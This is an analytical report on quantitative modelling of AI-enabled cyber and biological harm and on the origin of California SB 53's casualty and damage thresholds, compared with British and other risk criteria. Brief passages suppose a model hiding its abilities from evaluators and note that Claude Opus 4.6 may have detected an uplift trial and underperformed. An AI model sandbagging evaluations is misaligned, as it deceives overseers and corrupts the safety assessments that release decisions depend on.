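A computer then draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. The spread of results shows how uncertain the estimate is. In the ransomware example, if the success rate with AI were between 3% and 12%, the added harm would be between $400 million and $4 billion. An assessor could report the probability that the added harm exceeds $1 billion, which is more informative than a single estimate of the harm.

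Murray and colleagues tested their review process by secretly falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three. This suggests a reviewer can catch bad baseline figures, although the test involved one expert in a field with plenty of incident data.

Murray and colleagues also point out that if a model hides its abilities, or evaluators fail to draw them out, the score at the start of the calculation is too low, which would affect every estimate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI in the ransomware example raises the success rate to 30% instead of 6%. The average success rate becomes 8.4%, and the added harm rises from $1.6 billion to about $2.6 billion. They expect this uncertainty to outweigh any other once assessors include it.

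### Nine cyberattack scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, applies the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Its indicators are Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws that companies had paid rewards for.

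Nine cybersecurity experts made two rounds of estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business. For the other scenarios, the researchers had language models play security experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked their estimates for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated harm. The estimate rose further for an imagined system that could solve every benchmark task. Depending on the scenario, AI raised the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the success rate or the damage.

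The human experts disagreed most about the factors with no upper limit, such as the number of attempts, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The estimates are therefore least certain for the most capable models, which matter most in a catastrophic risk assessment. The simulated experts predicted less total risk than the humans and were more confident. Without data on actual AI-enabled attacks, nobody can tell which group was closer to the truth. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

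Neither benchmark measures how well a model deceives people, although the phishing scenarios depend on that ability. Cybench also quickly stopped being useful. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of its tasks in May 2024, but the best models were solving about 93% by the time another group considered it in July 2026.

### *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* on cyberattacks

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues extended the calculation to California's damage figure. They looked for minimum thresholds that all developers could share, based on expected harm for cyberattacks and biological weapons and on the pace of progress for automated AI research. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", while OpenAI's describes what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Converting both thresholds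 into dollars would make them comparable.

The baseline estimate of worldwide damage from cybercrime is $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It comes from a 2026 study by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined surveys of British businesses and American individuals with data on security spending. The FBI received reports of only $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, but most victims do not report to the FBI. The $500 billion includes what companies spend on defence, which SB 53 would not count as property damage.

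Anterola and colleagues divided this sum by type of attack and tier of attacker, using ten types and five tiers that ranged from low-skilled criminals to states. For ransomware against large companies, they assumed 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million in harm per success, or $100 billion in harm a year. They chose the figures for the ten types so that the total would be $500 billion.

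Their indicator is "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated company network) built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. To complete it, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack from start to finish. No model from before 2026 had done so. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten.

They used the completion rate directly as the chance that an AI-assisted attack on a large company succeeds. For ransomware, they assumed that AI would add 10% to the number of attempts. At Mythos Preview's level, the result is

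5,000 × 60% × $4 million = $12 billion

Across all ten types, a publicly available model at this level would add $67.9 billion a year.

Only $18 billion of that total depends on the range score. Almost all the rest comes from phishing, fraud and simple malware, for which the researchers assumed an increase in attempts and success. By this calculation, a model would add $49.9 billion if it never completed the range and $79.9 billion if it always did. Each completion in the ten test runs therefore adds $3 billion to the annual estimate, three times California's threshold. The count for GPT-5.5 is also in doubt, since *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports three completions instead of two.

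The researchers also estimated the success rate for attacks on large companies by multiplying the probabilities of the separate stages, which gave 8.4% instead of 60%. They did not resolve the discrepancy. With the 8.4% figure, the part of the estimate that depends on the range would fall from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

The estimate is lower, however, because the calculation counts only the extra attempts that AI brings about and assumes that AI doesn't make existing attackers more successful. If 60% of all 55,000 ransomware attempts succeeded, AI would add $32 billion in ransomware harm rather than $12 billion.

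#### How far access would have to fall

The estimate also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues gave each form of release an exposure factor relative to public access, and calculated the added harm for the low, central and high baseline values.

| Form of release | $100 billion baseline | $500 billion baseline | $1 trillion baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights published for anyone to download | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
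| Public access through the developer | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of its level under public access. The figure would be about 7% with the low baseline and about 0.7% with the high one.

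Vetting customers appears to achieve this, but the researchers warn that the exposure factors are their own unmeasured assumptions. They assumed that vetting would leave mid-tier criminals, who attack large companies, with 0.9% of the exposure they would have under public access. If the figure were 5%, the total for vetted access would rise from $0.32 billion to about $1.05 billion.

The estimate also leaves out the help that AI gives defenders, for example in finding and fixing flaws. The researchers calculated that even if this help cancelled all the added harm from low-skilled attackers, $18.25 billion would remain. But nearly all of that remainder depends on the range score, and the range has no defenders.

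They also apply the $1 billion figure differently from California. SB 53 applies it to a single incident, while they compare it with a year's harm from many incidents, most of them small. They describe it as an order-of-magnitude reference. A result of $67.9 billion suggests that public access could be very costly, but it does not show that any one attack would meet the statutory definition.

### How quickly an indicator wears out

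According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the simulation in The Last Ones. Once a model completes every run, the estimate stays at $79.9 billion, even if later models are more capable.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*). Experts had spent five months building the range, and AISI had expected it to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test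 in five hours*).

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the length doubles in less than the five months the experts take to build the test.

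The estimate of harm also depends heavily on the choice of range. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly finished The Last Ones but never solved Zero Energy. In the calculation by Anterola and colleagues, its score on The Last Ones would put its added harm near $80 billion, while its score on Zero Energy would put it at $49.9 billion. Neither range measures how often the model would succeed against real companies, whose defences vary from almost none to very strong.

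Some conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. OpenAI's safeguards were also off, so the result shows the model's capability rather than what a customer could get it to do. But the fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. At that price, an attacker could afford thousands of attempts, so the first factor in the formula could grow along with the second.

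Some harder tests still leave room to measure progress. In one, the security company Irregular had models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite. The higher score on Hard than on Medium challenges fits poorly with the method of Murray and colleagues, whose experts assume that a model able to solve a hard task can also solve the easier ones.

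The estimate of exposure also becomes less reliable over time. The Decoder reports that models whose weights anyone can download trail the best closed models by about seven months on The Last Ones. If that gap persists, a developer that cuts access to 1.5% delays public access to the ability by about that long. An assessor would then have to recalculate the baseline to include the freely available model.

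### Why biology yielded no number

Anterola and colleagues tried the same calculation for biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars, and stopped before reaching a result. For cyberattacks, records of past incidents give a rough idea of the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage. There have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so all three factors would be guesses that nobody could check against past attacks.

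They also found no suitable indicator. Each candidate test had at least one of three faults: models had already mastered it, only one company used it, or it covered only part of the path from an idea to an attack. The best models score about 52% on a test of practical virology, compared with about 22% for human experts, but this test also covers only part of that path.

This matters because the chances of getting through each stage are multiplied together. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of getting through the planning stage and a 0.2% chance of getting through all the physical stages that follow, or 0.1% overall. Perfect advice on planning can at most double the overall chance to 0.2%. A modest improvement in the physical stages, raising their combined chance from 0.2% to 1%, would multiply it by five. The researchers expect such improvements as AI spreads to laboratory automation and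 biological design, so physical barriers may offer less protection in future. There may also be several ways past a barrier, in which case a single figure would overstate how much it protects.

Uplift studies come closest to providing the data needed for the calculation. Anthropic's trials found that Claude Opus 4 improved people's scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the factor of two that the company had set in advance as a warning sign. Claude Opus 4.6 improved scores slightly less than Claude Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so the differences may be noise. Claude Opus 4.6 may also have detected the trial and performed below its ability.

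An earlier trial by RAND, a research organisation, compared attack plans written using the AI models of the time with plans written using only the internet. It found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. That result is weak evidence about current models.

#### Asking experts for the total

The Forecasting Research Institute collected direct estimates of risk instead of calculating it stage by stage. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), it asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and fell back to 0.4% with safeguards on the models and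 compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genes.

These answers convert easily into expected harm. A rise of 1.2 percentage points in the chance of at least 100,000 deaths adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. The answers also fit SB 53 better than an annual total does, because they give the probability of a single event far above the casualty threshold.

Most of the experts thought models would not reach the specified level until after 2030, but tests in 2025 indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it. The experts' forecast of AI progress was therefore wrong by years. This is a reason to be careful with their forecast of its consequences, although predicting AI progress and judging biological danger require different knowledge.

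Their estimate of the danger is much harder to check, because ten years without such an epidemic would barely help to distinguish a yearly chance of 1.5% from one of 0.3%. A decade would pass without one 86% of the time if the true chance were 1.5%, and 97% of the time if it were 0.3%.

### From harm thresholds to capability thresholds

Such estimates are too uncertain to justify approving a model at $0.9 billion of added harm and rejecting it at $1.1 billion. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed using them less directly, to help set capability thresholds. A company, or preferably a regulator, first decides how much risk is tolerable. Risk modelling then helps identify the capability level at which a model would exceed that risk, and the company uses that level as its threshold. It bases release decisions mainly on whether a model has crossed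 the threshold.

Suppose the tolerable limit is $1 billion in added harm a year. Experts consider five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty and estimate that a model able to solve the third would add $400 million a year, and one able to solve the fourth $1.6 billion. The company could require stronger safeguards for any model that solves the fourth task, or the third if it wanted a margin for error. Its staff would then debate the estimates while setting the threshold, not just before a release, when there is commercial pressure to produce a low estimate.

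However, a capability threshold can go out of date without anyone noticing. Once attacks become cheaper or defences improve, the fourth task no longer corresponds to $1.6 billion. If risk estimates became more reliable, Koessler and colleagues would give them a more direct role in decisions.

Anterola and colleagues follow this proposal. A model reaches their lowest capability threshold for cyberattacks if it completes one run of The Last Ones within a fixed budget of 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The budget matters because models complete more of the attack when they can use more tokens. OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for cyber risk and added safeguards. Mythos Preview completed more runs than GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, whereas a shared threshold would have applied to both models.

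The researchers require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run can't set off the trigger. But with the type of interval they chose, a single completed run is enough to put the lower end above zero, so the requirement doesn't prevent this. Ten runs can also miss a real ability. A model with a 5% chance of completing each run has about a 60% chance of failing all ten.

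They also say that this threshold would stand even if their dollar estimates changed, because going from no completed attacks to some is important in itself. This makes the threshold more robust, but it also means the harm calculation did not determine where they set it. California's $1 billion figure helped show why the ability matters and how far access might need to fall.

### The dispute over false precision

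Most of the inputs to a figure such as $67.9 billion are assumptions, but readers may take it for a measurement and forget the conditions behind it. A company that picks its own inputs can often reach the answer it wants. The estimates may also leave out the worst cases. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk where a few extreme events cause most of the harm, and that choosing scenarios with historical precedents favours familiar attacks over new ones.

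Engineers have estimated the risk of nuclear accidents in this way since the 1970s, but they can list most of the ways a reactor might fail. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that the same is not true of general-purpose AI, which people use in open-ended settings. After a workshop with 22 experts, they reported no consensus on the best current methods, even though the European code of practice tells companies to use them.

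A company that rates a risk has to estimate the harm, even if it doesn't write the estimate down. When Anthropic rates a risk as "low", it has implicitly judged how many people would try to misuse its models, how often they would succeed and how much harm they would do. Readers who disagree cannot tell from the rating alone which of these judgements they dispute. With a written calculation, they could change one input and check whether the conclusion still holds.

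Numerical predictions are also easier to prove wrong. If a calculation predicts that AI will multiply the damage from a type of attack by ten and the yearly statistics do not change, something in the calculation is mistaken. Almost any result would be consistent with a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage. The check is less conclusive in practice because models and defences change at the same time, and Murray and colleagues accept that it is hard to attribute a trend to one level of AI ability.

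Numerical estimates are easiest to justify when the conclusion holds across the plausible range of assumptions. Anterola and colleagues' estimate for public access is at least 13 times the $1 billion threshold at every baseline. If AI brought only a tenth of the extra attempts they assumed, the figure would still be about $1.4 billion at the lowest baseline, without allowing for better defences. Their estimate for vetted access is much less robust, because a change of a few percentage points in how often capable criminals get through vetting, which has not been measured, can move it past $1 billion. A developer would have to measure that rate to establish whether vetting is enough.

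## How the numbers are justified

Anterola and colleagues compared their estimates with $1 billion because California's law used that figure. The Assembly's analyses of SB 53 explain little about why the legislature chose it, and their discussion of the definition gives no reason for cutting the casualty figure from 100 people to 50 during the debate.

Lawmakers can defend a casualty or damage threshold by pointing to earlier laws, weighing costs against benefits, or asking how large an accident the public will tolerate. They can also settle on a figure that will win enough votes. These approaches lead to different numbers, and the public record contains evidence mainly of precedent and compromise.

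### The legislative record

SB 53's casualty threshold was 100 when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill on July 16, 2025. The committee's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), says the threshold is high so that "only the most dire situations are captured". This explains the choice of a high number, but it would support 50, 100 or 1,000 equally well.

By September 2, the figure was 50. The floor analysis of that version, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), gives the new number without comment. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), for a hearing on September 11, reuses much of the July discussion but replaces 100 with 50 and drops the sentence about dire situations. It also lists 13 ways in which amendments had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The list omits the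 casualty figure, perhaps because halving it broadened the definition.

Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, described the main amendments at the September hearing without mentioning the casualty figure, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). When the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked him for the worst scenario, he named weapons, attacks on the banking system or the electric grid, and cybercrime that affects "a huge number of people". Nobody asked him to specify the number. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders.

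Compromise is therefore a plausible explanation, but the terms of any bargain over this number are not public. Other parts of the definition became narrower over the same summer. The July text covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and the final text covers only a single incident. A single attack with 60 casualties now qualifies, but a scheme of three attacks with 40 casualties each no longer does. The bill's supporters may have obtained the lower number in return for the narrower wording, though nobody said so at the hearing.

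Opponents also focused on the wording. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complained that the definition was vague and lacked "clear and objective thresholds", according to the California Legislature. But the casualty and damage figures are the most objective part of the definition, so the criticism applies better to terms such as "material".

New York's legislators openly discussed their casualty figure, which was 100 when the Assembly debated the RAISE Act. Jacob Blumencranz asked about a model that brought down a plane carrying 87 passengers. That crash would not have counted as a critical harm, but one that killed 110 people would have. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, replied that existing law already dealt with liability after a disaster, and that the bill only identified the extreme cases developers had to plan for. "We had to draw the line somewhere," he said.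 New York later adopted California's figure, under which the crash with 87 deaths would be large enough to count.

Bores's answer is a reasonable defense of having a numerical threshold, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should be 100. A law with any such threshold has to treat cases just above and just below it differently, so the same answer would defend a threshold of 50 equally well.

### Precedent

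California's earlier bill, SB 1047, provided a model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* describes a version whose damage threshold applied to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and to autonomous criminal conduct by an AI model. SB 1047 inspired New York's RAISE Act, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025). The RAISE Act's original figures matched those in the July 2025 version of SB 53.

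New York and Illinois copied California's casualty threshold of 50 people, and Anthropic used it in its draft federal bill. The earlier bill that California could cite had no casualty number and set the damage figure at $500 million. Precedent can therefore explain why the later laws agree with California's, but not how California arrived at 50 people or $1 billion.

If New York had kept its threshold of 100, developers would have had to apply two definitions to the same test results. Avoiding this was a good reason to adopt California's threshold of 50, whether or not 50 is the best number. It also gives each state a reason not to change the threshold alone, so the number may last a long time even though nobody explained why it was chosen.

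### Lives, injuries and dollars

Together, the casualty and damage thresholds imply that one casualty is equivalent to $20 million in property damage ($1 billion divided by 50). The July version, which set the casualty threshold at 100 people, implied $10 million.

US agencies have an official figure to compare with these numbers, the value of a statistical life. It is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 for a safety measure that lowers each person's risk by one in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives that value for analyses that use 2025 as their base year.

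The official value of $14.2 million per death is about 1.4 times the $10 million implied by the July version of SB 53, and the $20 million implied by the final law is about 1.4 times the official value. At $14.2 million each, about 70 deaths would equal $1 billion. The comparison therefore gives no reason to prefer the final law's threshold of 50 deaths to the July version's 100.

The gap is much wider for injuries. Using a medical scale of severity, the department values a serious injury at 0.105 of a death, a severe one at 0.266 and a critical one at 0.593. California counts a serious injury as one casualty, the same as a death.

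| Outcome | Value at $14.2 million per death |
|---|---|
| 101 deaths | $1.43 billion |
| 51 deaths | $724 million |
| 51 critical injuries | $429 million |
| 51 severe injuries | $193 million |
| 51 serious injuries | $76 million |

An attack that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody would cross California's casualty threshold, but the injuries would be valued at less than a thirteenth of the $1 billion damage threshold. It would take 671 such injuries to reach $1 billion. SB 53 does not define "serious injury", so a court need not use the medical scale, but even 51 critical injuries would be valued at less than half of $1 billion.

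Legislators could answer that they never meant the two figures to be equal. The value of a statistical life helps agencies decide how much to spend on small reductions in risk, such as those from a safer road junction, and is not meant to price the lives lost in a massacre. People may also consider deaths in a catastrophe worse than the same number of separate deaths. A 38% premium on each life would make 51 deaths worth $1 billion. But for 51 serious injuries to be worth that much, the department's value for each injury would have to be 13 times higher, which is difficult to explain as a premium for catastrophes.

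A simpler defence is that a casualty threshold should be easier to reach than a property threshold, because the main purpose of the law is to protect people. The figures fit that view, but they also mean that an assessor cannot assume any harm valued below $1 billion is too small for the law.

A full cost-benefit analysis would weigh the harm prevented by a lower threshold against the extra work of assessing smaller disasters. The California Legislature reported an estimate that the Department of Justice would need about $2 million a year to run and enforce an earlier version of SB 53. At the official value of a life, preventing one death every seven years would cover that cost. In the debate on New York's bill, Bores pointed out that a memo opposing it estimated that a company would need one full-time employee to comply.

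If the costs are that low, this reasoning would support a threshold well below 50. But the costs might rise as the threshold fell, because assessors would have many more scenarios to study, and a detailed risk model of a single scenario can take a month of part-time expert work. The Assembly's discussion of the definition does not compare the costs and benefits of different thresholds.

### Public tolerance of large accidents

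Fifty deaths in one accident usually cause more public alarm than the same number in separate accidents. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), takes this into account when it oversees sites that hold dangerous chemicals. In guidance quoted in HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, its lawyers tell staff to consider "large numbers of people being killed in one go" when they judge whether the cost of a safety measure is out of proportion to its benefit.

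This attitude could justify California's single-incident condition, which excludes harms that build up through many small events. But the attitude does not determine a particular number, because public tolerance also depends on who is harmed and who was responsible for them. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives the example of four young people who died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993. The historical risk of death in such activities was low, and the government normally required licences only for activities that could endanger many people. But a public consultation supported licensing providers of adventure activities, and the rules took effect in 1996.

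If four deaths can lead to a national licensing system, an AI-assisted attack that killed 20 people might cause a much stronger reaction. SB 53's casualty figure would exclude such an attack. A threshold based on public tolerance might therefore have to be lower than 50, or depend on factors other than the number of victims.

### The missing probability

Safety regulators who use casualty figures to judge future risks usually combine them with a frequency. Britain's Health and Safety Executive divides risks into three regions. It normally rules out activities in the unacceptable region, whatever their benefits. In the tolerable region, operators may continue if they assess the risk properly, review it periodically and keep it as low as reasonably practicable. Risks in the broadly acceptable region usually need no further action beyond reasonably practicable measures.

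Britain's upper limit on the risk to an individual member of the public is a one-in-10,000 chance of death per year. A separate criterion for large accidents treats one that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. California also uses a figure of 50, but this may be a coincidence, since the Assembly committee did not mention the British rule when it discussed the definition.

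A limit on individual risk would be a poor guide to catastrophic risk from AI because the danger is spread over so many people. If there were a 1% chance each year of an attack that killed 390 of California's roughly 39 million residents at random, each resident's yearly risk of dying in it would be one in 10 million, a thousandth of the British individual limit. But that 1% chance would be 50 times the limit for large accidents.

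Engineers often show these risks on a graph called an F-N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, *N*, and the vertical axis shows *F*, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least that many people. A regulator can draw a line across the graph and require the curve to stay below it. A line through the British point that allowed equal expected deaths at every scale would be

*F* = 0.01 ÷ *N*

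which permits 50 deaths once in 5,000 years and 500 deaths once in 50,000. A Dutch guideline for hazardous sites uses a steeper line, *F* = 0.001 ÷ *N*². Ten times as many deaths must then be 100 times less likely. At 50 deaths, it allows one accident in 2.5 million years, which is 500 times stricter than the British criterion. On this graph, SB 53's casualty threshold would be a vertical line just to the right of 50, with no limit on the height of the curve beyond it.

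Aviation and nuclear regulators also set limits on probability. Aircraft designers must show that the chance of a failure likely to destroy a large passenger aircraft is no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals compare the risk from a reactor with everyday risks. The possibility of a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a typical nearby resident's risk of prompt death from all other accidents.

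| Rule | Severity | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| British large-accident criterion | 50 or more deaths in one event | Intolerable above one in 5,000 a year |
| Dutch guideline for hazardous sites | *N* or more deaths | 0.001 ÷ *N*² a year |
| Large passenger aircraft | A failure likely to destroy the aircraft | About one in a billion per flight hour |
| US nuclear safety goal | Prompt death of a nearby resident | 0.1% of the risk from other accidents |
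| China's highest tier of workplace accident | 30 deaths, 100 serious injuries or 100 million yuan in direct losses | None |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" |

China's tiers have no probability because they classify accidents that have already happened. Accidents in the highest tier, for example, require an investigation by the central government. SB 53 uses its threshold similarly when it requires developers to report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. But it also uses the threshold to assess possible future events, which requires a probability as well as a severity. Unlike California's law, China's rule sets a threshold for serious injuries more than three times as high as its threshold for deaths.

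If a law doesn't specify a probability, two developers can read it differently. One might decide that a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of 60 deaths is material and describe it in its release report, while another might leave out a one-in-100 chance because it expects the attack to fail. Each could argue that it applied the law in good faith. A reader who compared the two reports might wrongly conclude that the first company's model was more dangerous.

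Leaving out a probability threshold also has advantages. Nobody can yet estimate the chance of a biological attack with much confidence, and a company that had to stay below a fixed probability would have a strong reason to choose favourable assumptions. The word "material" lets a court consider the quality of the evidence as well as the estimate. The omission also matters less in a disclosure law, where the worst result is a report that covers too much or too little, than in a law that prohibits risky releases.

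The same argument took place over nuclear power. In its document on the risks from nuclear power stations, HSE recalled that many experts thought the numbers too uncertain and too hard for most people to grasp, but it concluded that the public should have an accurate account of important industrial risks. Short of setting a legal limit, California could require each developer to state in its framework the probability above which it treats a catastrophe as material. Developers would still choose their own standards, but readers could compare them.

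Britain's Health and Safety Executive accepts that society may reject a hazard because its consequences are too extreme, however unlikely they are. This reasoning could apply to an AI system that might kill most of humanity. It is harder to apply to 51 deaths, since Britain permits activities that could kill that many people if the chance is low enough and the operators take reasonable precautions.

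### Applying the British criterion to a developer

If California adopted the British criterion for deaths, a developer would have to show that the yearly chance of its models contributing to an event with at least 50 deaths was no more than one in 5,000, or 0.02%.

The developer could not show from experience alone that the chance of such an event is no more than one in 5,000 a year. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule used for clean test results, that would take 15,000 years without one, so the developer would have to rely on a risk model. If people made 100 attempts a year at mass murder with the help of its models, each attempt could have no more than about a one-in-500,000 chance of success. The developer would need evidence about how often its filters fail, how many of those attackers could obtain materials, and how often the police would stop them.

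Existing estimates suggest that the AI industry might not meet this standard. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected more capable AI to raise the yearly chance of a major epidemic by 1.2 percentage points. That is 60 times the British limit, for a disaster at least 2,000 times as large. Even with the safeguards they considered, the expected increase was five times the limit. These are uncertain judgements about AI as a whole, so they do not show that any one developer would fail. But an assessor who claimed that a company was below the limit would have to explain why its share of the risk was so small.

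The state would also have to decide what the limit applied to. The British criterion concerns a single industrial site or activity. If California applied it to each developer and ten developers each just met it, the chance of at least one such disaster would be about one in 500 a year, assuming the risks were independent. If it applied to each model, a company could increase its allowed risk by offering more models. A limit for the whole industry would avoid both problems, but regulators would have to divide it among competitors.

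Under HSE's approach, a developer below the limit would still have to keep reducing the risk as far as reasonably practicable. If a better filter cost $1 million a year and prevented most of the remaining misuse, the developer could not refuse it merely because its risk estimate was already below one in 5,000. SB 53 has no such rule and lets each company choose its safeguards in its own framework.

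The British criterion is less strict in practice than it sounds. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, the regulator's policy is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, where the concern is how many people an accident could kill rather than the danger to any one of them. HSE asks companies to adopt cheap or reasonably priced measures voluntarily and expects larger improvements as they replace old plant. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, the safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues also warn against using such criteria mechanically. California would therefore be stricter than Britain if it copied the number into law and fined companies that exceeded it.

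### Absolute and marginal risk

The British criterion limits absolute risk, the total chance that an activity causes a disaster. Some policymakers prefer to judge AI by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to existing dangers. The California Report recommended this approach, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presented SB 53's definition as a way of following it. The committee reasoned that each ability listed in the definition would have required expert knowledge before frontier models existed. For example, a search engine could direct someone to facts about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model could combine those facts and guide the person through making a pathogen.

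The definition addresses marginal risk through conditions such as the requirement of a material contribution and the exclusion for public information, not through the numbers. If a disaster causes 51 casualties, all of them count toward the threshold even if it would probably have happened without AI. The early version of SB 1047 addressed marginal risk more explicitly by covering only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

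The case for marginal risk is strongest when one company decides whether to release one model. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding the model prevents little harm and denies its benefits to everyone else. An absolute limit could stop a company from releasing a model that would not make the world more dangerous.

But small additions accumulate. Suppose the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack is 1%, and each of ten new models raises it by a tenth of its current level. The first adds only 0.1 percentage points. After all ten, the chance is

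1% × 1.1^10

or about 2.6%. Every company could truthfully report that its own model had made little difference. A legislature is in a better position than any of them to prevent this, because it can restrict all the developers at once. This makes marginal risk more suitable for a company's own decisions than for a law that covers the whole industry.

The choice of baseline can limit the problem. If each developer compares its model with the world before generative AI, it has to count all the danger the model could create by itself, even if nine rivals offer the same help. SB 53 has a similar rule for information. A developer cannot excuse its model's output on the grounds that another foundation model provides the same information. The act sets no equivalent baseline for other kinds of help, such as carrying out a cyberattack.

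European railway engineers combine the two approaches in a rule known by its French initials, GAMAB. It requires a new system, as a whole, to be at least as safe as existing equivalent systems. The engineers compare total risks, so a new signalling system cannot pass just because it adds little to the old one's risk. The rule also keeps safety from getting worse over time, because each new system has to be at least as safe as the last.

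This works on railways partly because engineers have decades of accident records and a new system usually replaces an old one. AI developers have neither advantage. A general-purpose model has no obvious equivalent, since it might be compared with a search engine, a human expert or last year's model. Old models often remain in use after new ones are released, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. Ten models, each as safe as the last, could therefore create more risk together than one would alone.

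Another proposal is to decide in advance which risks are intolerable. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, leading developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless they were adequately mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This resembles the top region of the British system, where a risk is unacceptable regardless of the benefits. A company could not justify releasing a dangerous model on the grounds that a competitor had already released one, as it could under a purely marginal standard.

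However, the companies chose their own thresholds, and a company could define intolerable risk so narrowly that no model would ever reach it. Koessler and colleagues would prefer a regulator to decide how much risk is tolerable. California's harm threshold could form part of such a rule, but the state would first have to add a probability and decide what a developer must do when the risk exceeds the limit.

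### Revision and inflation

California has no routine process for revisiting the casualty and damage thresholds, and the Department of Technology's yearly review does not cover them. The July version of SB 53 had no such process either. It let the Attorney General change which developers the law covered, but not the thresholds.

A compute threshold goes out of date as developers learn to train better models with fewer operations, whereas 51 deaths will be as serious in 2035 as in 2025. The damage threshold also goes out of date, because inflation reduces what $1 billion can buy. Even the casualty figure might need revision if experience showed that it excluded the disasters people cared about most. HSE notes that public expectations of safety change over time and can differ between societies.

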